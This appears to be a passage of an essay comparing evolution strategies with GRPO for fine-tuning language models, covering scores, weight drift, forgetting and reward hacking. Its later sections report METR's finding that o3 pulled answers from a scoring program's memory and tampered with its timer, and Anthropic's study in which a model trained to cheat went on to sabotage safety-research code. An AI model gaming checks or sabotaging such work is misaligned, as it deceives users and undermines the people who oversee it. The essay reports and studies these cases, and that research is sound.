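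$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Copy $i$ has the weights $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1. Its z-score $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeded the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

GRPO keeps the weights fixed while it explores. The model answers each question several times, and the answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. It then calculates the gradient that makes the better answers more likely.

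As in the amoeba model, small perturbations make the average step follow the gradient:

$$E[\Delta\theta] \approx \frac{\alpha\sigma}{s}\nabla F$$

Here $F$ is the reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the copies' rewards.

ES is still not natural selection. Nothing in it survives or reproduces, because engineers throw away all the copies after each step. A bad copy influences the result as much as a good one, because the model moves away from the bad copy's changes. Engineers also choose the reward, and they start from a model trained by gradient descent on text. ES is probably closer to gradient descent than natural selection is, because it averages many mutations before updating the model. With 30 copies and $\alpha = \sigma/2$, the usual settings in these experiments, the random change to a weight in one step is about an eleventh as large as a single mutation.

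### Which method scores higher

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to tune all the weights of billion-parameter language models with evolution strategies (ES). Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 (3 × 7 + 25). In the newest version of the paper, ES beats every reinforcement learning method they tried on all seven models, scoring 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points higher than the best of them. They used the same ES settings throughout but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run.

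Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, came to the opposite ranking. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was usually about 3 or 4 points or less. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown, so their scores can be put side by side (in per cent):

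| Model | Qiu and colleagues: best reinforcement learning | Qiu and colleagues: ES | Abdi and colleagues: GRPO | Abdi and colleagues: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

On the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same results with ES but not with GRPO, which did more than twice as well for Abdi and colleagues. On the Qwen model, both methods did much better for Abdi and colleagues. They had changed the number format and put the puzzles into the chat layout that Qwen models expect, and they report that both changes helped ES in some cases.

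So the ranking depends heavily on how well each group set up its methods. Qiu and colleagues' own results also suggest this. On their smallest model, switching from one implementation of GRPO to another raised the score from 0.5 to 13.0 per cent, while switching from the better implementation to ES added only 1.4 percentage points.

Later work hasn't produced a clear winner either. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on four tasks. After 300 steps, ES was ahead on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave the two methods equal computation and found that GRPO improved the average accuracy of single answers more. ES did better when the model had 32 attempts at each question and only one had to be right.

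Ba and colleagues take this as a sign that ES preserves more ways of reasoning than GRPO does. That is plausible for open-ended problems. But some of their tests are multiple-choice, and 32 random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A higher score with 32 attempts on such a test may show only that the model varies its guesses more.

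ES works with 30 copies, although earlier researchers used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, the company lab behind the original ES result, suggests that only a few directions in the space of weights matter for a given task, so many random perturbations point partly in a useful direction. Ba and colleagues found some support for this when they compared populations of 16 and 64. Using the smaller population lowered the reward by 0.035 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

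This helps to explain why the methods reach similar scores. It also limits what the comparison shows, because a model that has already learned language from text may need only a small adjustment to solve puzzles. ES might do much worse if training started from random weights.

### Short answers and nonsense answers

Qiu and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the question of goals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, with a reward based only on conciseness. A model could therefore score well with short correct answers or with short rubbish, which would be reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend).

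They also measured how far training had changed the model's behaviour, using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to possible outputs. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. Some GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which takes away reward as the divergence grows, while ES had no penalty. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps and reported the settings whose average reward was above 0.85:

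| Method | Reward (± standard deviation) | KL divergence | Reward hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 | No |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 | No |

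When the penalty was small or absent, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in meaningless symbols. ES never did, although nothing in its reward discouraged such answers. The averages leave out the models that hacked, so the first two rows make GRPO's behaviour look more normal than it was.

Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO's results varied 15.5 times as much as those of ES. That figure matches the largest GRPO deviation in the table divided by the smallest ES deviation. When each method uses its best-scoring setting, the ratio is about five, which still clearly favors ES.

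Their explanation is that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of models. With perturbations of ordinary size, it climbs a smoothed version of the reward:

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = E[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)]$$

Suppose a model that gives short, sensible answers scores 0.9, and so do nearly all its perturbed copies. Another model scores 1.0 by printing a single symbol, but only one in five of its perturbed copies still does this, and the rest ramble and score 0.3. The second model's smoothed reward is then $0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$, so ES favors the sensible model even though the hack has the higher reward.

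They add that GRPO picks each word partly at random, so it has more chances to find a single word or symbol that earns a high reward. They call the smoothing account a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

If they are right, the limit equivalence could not have predicted the result, because the benefit comes entirely from the size of the mutations and the proofs assume that mutations are vanishingly small. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, $F_\sigma$ becomes $F$ and the protection disappears. This is awkward for a pessimist who wants to use the equivalence to support the frequency claim, because the reward left two outcomes open, as in the two-feature example, and the choice of update rule seems to have affected which one the model reached.

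The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model, one reward and four runs per setting. A moderate penalty was also enough to stop GRPO from hacking the reward. Smoothing doesn't protect against a proxy that persists when the weights change slightly. If perturbed copies of the rating network still rate confident falsehoods higher, averaging over the copies doesn't help.

### Why the weights travel so far

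Every group that measured the weights found a much bigger difference than one would expect from the scores. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown for 500 steps and found that ES moved its weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. ES changed nearly all of the weights, whereas GRPO left about 95 per cent of them almost unchanged.

Their GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, which discourages movement and might have exaggerated the contrast. Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty, and their ES model still moved between 87 and 107 times as far as their GRPO model. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, the ratio was between 41 and 44 for all four models.

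Most of this movement is noise. The z-scores always have the same spread, so ES takes a step of about the same length even when the copies' rewards differ only slightly. If the perturbations had nothing to do with the reward, each step would add a random number with variance $\alpha^2/N$ to every weight. After $T$ steps, a model with $d$ weights would be at a typical distance of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Td}{N}}$$

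from its starting point. Hoy and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and a model with about 4 billion weights. After 100 steps the formula gives 86.6, and they measured 87.3. After 400 steps it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. A model stumbling about at random would have moved almost exactly as far as one that was learning four tasks.

The formula also suggests why the ratio was so much larger for Abdi and colleagues. With their settings, it gives a distance of about 79, close to the first figure for Hoy and colleagues. A ratio of 1,000 implies that the GRPO model in Abdi and colleagues' experiment moved only about 0.08, compared with 1.0 for Hoy and colleagues. The penalty may be part of the reason, but the models and other training settings also differed.

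A larger population would reduce the wandering only slowly. Hoy and colleagues would have needed about 230,000 copies per step, instead of 30, to bring the random part of the 100-step distance down to the 1.0 that GRPO moved. The small population is therefore a serious confound in any comparison of the two methods' average behaviour. Whitelam and colleagues recovered the gradient path by averaging many evolved networks, but none of these groups did anything similar with language models.

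Even so, the solutions are more alike than the distances suggest. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of their ES and GRPO models in different proportions, accuracy stayed near or above what one would expect from the two originals. Their explanation is that the models differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the tasks. The useful parts of the changes are tiny by comparison, so the two models' overall changes in weights are almost perpendicular.

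Ba and colleagues also undid the small weight changes in their ES models, restoring the original value of every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less. This reversed between 78 and 93 per cent of the changes, depending on the model, but accuracy on the training task stayed about the same. Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from the few larger changes.

In the two models that Ba and colleagues examined closely, ES and GRPO made their largest changes in different places. Most of the 100 largest ES changes were in normalisation weights, which rescale signals between parts of the network. GRPO's 100 largest changes were all in the weights that turn words into numbers in one model, and all in the weights that turn the network's final numbers back into words in the other. Similar scores therefore don't show that the two methods change a model in the same way.

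### Whether the distance causes forgetting

Abdi and colleagues think this wandering does real damage. While they trained the Qwen model on Countdown, they kept testing it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The model trained with ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling as training continued and ended about 10 per cent below its peak. The HellaSwag accuracy of the model trained with GRPO stayed steady.

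They blame the size of the weight changes, but they observed only that the two went together. Their test also covered one model, one new task and one old skill. The follow-ups cover more ground and disagree with each other:

| | Abdi and colleagues | Hoy and colleagues | Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested for forgetting | One, with 1.5 billion weights | One with 4 billion, one with 3 billion | Four, with 1.5 to 7 billion |
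| Training | 200 examples of one task | 200 examples each of four tasks in turn | One or two passes through a larger dataset |
| Other skills after ES | HellaSwag down about 10% | General knowledge down 3.7 points, instruction-following up 2.2 | Mostly preserved |
| Other skills after GRPO | HellaSwag steady | General knowledge up 0.8 points, instruction-following down 1.3 | Mostly preserved |

Ba and colleagues suggest that the model in the earlier study overfitted, learning the examples in its small training set too closely. The weights of their own models changed a lot, but the models still did well on tasks they hadn't been trained on. For all three models trained on school mathematics, average accuracy on five other tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO when the models had 32 attempts at each question.

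ES does less well when the model gets only one attempt at each question. On the same five tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 53.8 to 53.3 per cent under ES and rose to 54.7 under GRPO. The half-point drop is much smaller than the loss Abdi and colleagues found, but the claim that ES preserves skills better than GRPO depends on allowing many attempts.

Overfitting also doesn't explain all the results. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task and saw no sign of overfitting when they trained on one task at a time, yet their ES model lost general knowledge over four tasks. Performance on earlier tasks also fell. Their Llama model scored 37.4 per cent on Countdown after ES training on that task, but 20.3 per cent after three more tasks. Under GRPO, without a KL penalty, the score rose from 37.8 to 40.3. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures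 may partly reflect chance.

The length of training probably also matters. Hoy and colleagues found that the Qwen model's earlier skills declined sharply with 300 ES steps per task but were fairly stable with 100. This fits their view that a pretrained model keeps its abilities under random changes up to a certain distance, then starts to lose them. Moving the model in a random direction damaged its other skills about as much as moving it in the ES direction.

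ES doesn't always cause forgetting, but it carries a risk that GRPO largely avoided in these tests. This matters for the argument from evolution because two methods with the same average direction and similar scores had different side effects. The reward didn't determine whether a model would forget or reward hack, and it likewise wouldn't determine whether a model acquired an unintended goal.

### What trained models turn out to pursue

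Lost skills and strings of meaningless symbols are not goals, so evidence about goals has to come from how trained models behave when the intended goal and other possible goals would lead to different actions. The result fits the evolutionary pattern if the model pursues something that merely accompanied reward in training, and the breeding pattern if it reliably does what developers selected it to do, perhaps with side effects.

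In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a model pursuing its score in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. METR found hacks in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on research tasks where the model could usually see the scoring code, but in under 1 per cent on a broader set of tasks. METR later asked o3 whether it had done what the user wanted, and o3 said no.

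This result supports the pessimists less than it seems to. o3 understood the user's wishes and acted against them, but the argument from evolution predicts that a system won't aim at what its training rewarded. o3's training probably rewarded passing automatic tests. If so, a model that pursues a high score is aiming at almost exactly what was rewarded. The human equivalent would be a man who donates to every sperm bank he can find, not a couple who use contraception. The case is closer to the breeding pattern, with a badly chosen trait. However, METR couldn't inspect o3's training, and o3 may have learned a habit of taking shortcuts without caring about the score itself.

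A simpler idea explains this result just as well as the equivalence does. Any process that strengthens whatever scores well will strengthen cheating that scores well, whether or not the process uses gradients.

Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is more informative because the researchers controlled the training. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, for example, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases.

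The sabotage doesn't fit the usual evolutionary pattern, because it had not accompanied success in training the way sweetness accompanied nutrition for our ancestors. A breeder selecting for one trait wouldn't expect it either, although breeders do get unwanted traits along with the ones they select. The most likely explanation is that the model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too, and learning to cheat may have shifted its representation of its own character.

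A further test supports this. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the update rule stayed the same, and the main change was an instruction in the prompt. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to such an instruction.

The equivalence would have held in both versions of the experiment, so it couldn't have predicted the difference between them. The study doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers supplied the ideas for cheating and picked tasks that allowed it. But it does establish the possibility claim for a modern language model, without relying on evidence from human evolution.

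The breeding pattern also has direct support. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Optimists would expect this result if people can name a fault and then train or otherwise adjust a model to reduce it. The equivalence gave no reason to expect either this result or its opposite. The result is impressive for known faults, but mitigating a fault may not remove it, and the count can't include faults that nobody thought to target.

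Researchers could test the equivalence more directly by repeating the Anthropic study with ES in place of gradient-based training. They would keep the documents, tasks and rewards the same and count how often the model tried sabotage once it had learned to cheat. Similar rates across many runs would be the first evidence that the match between update rules extends to goals. Different rates would mean that two methods can be poor guides to each other's results even when their updates have the same average direction, and human evolution differs from AI training in much more than its update rule.
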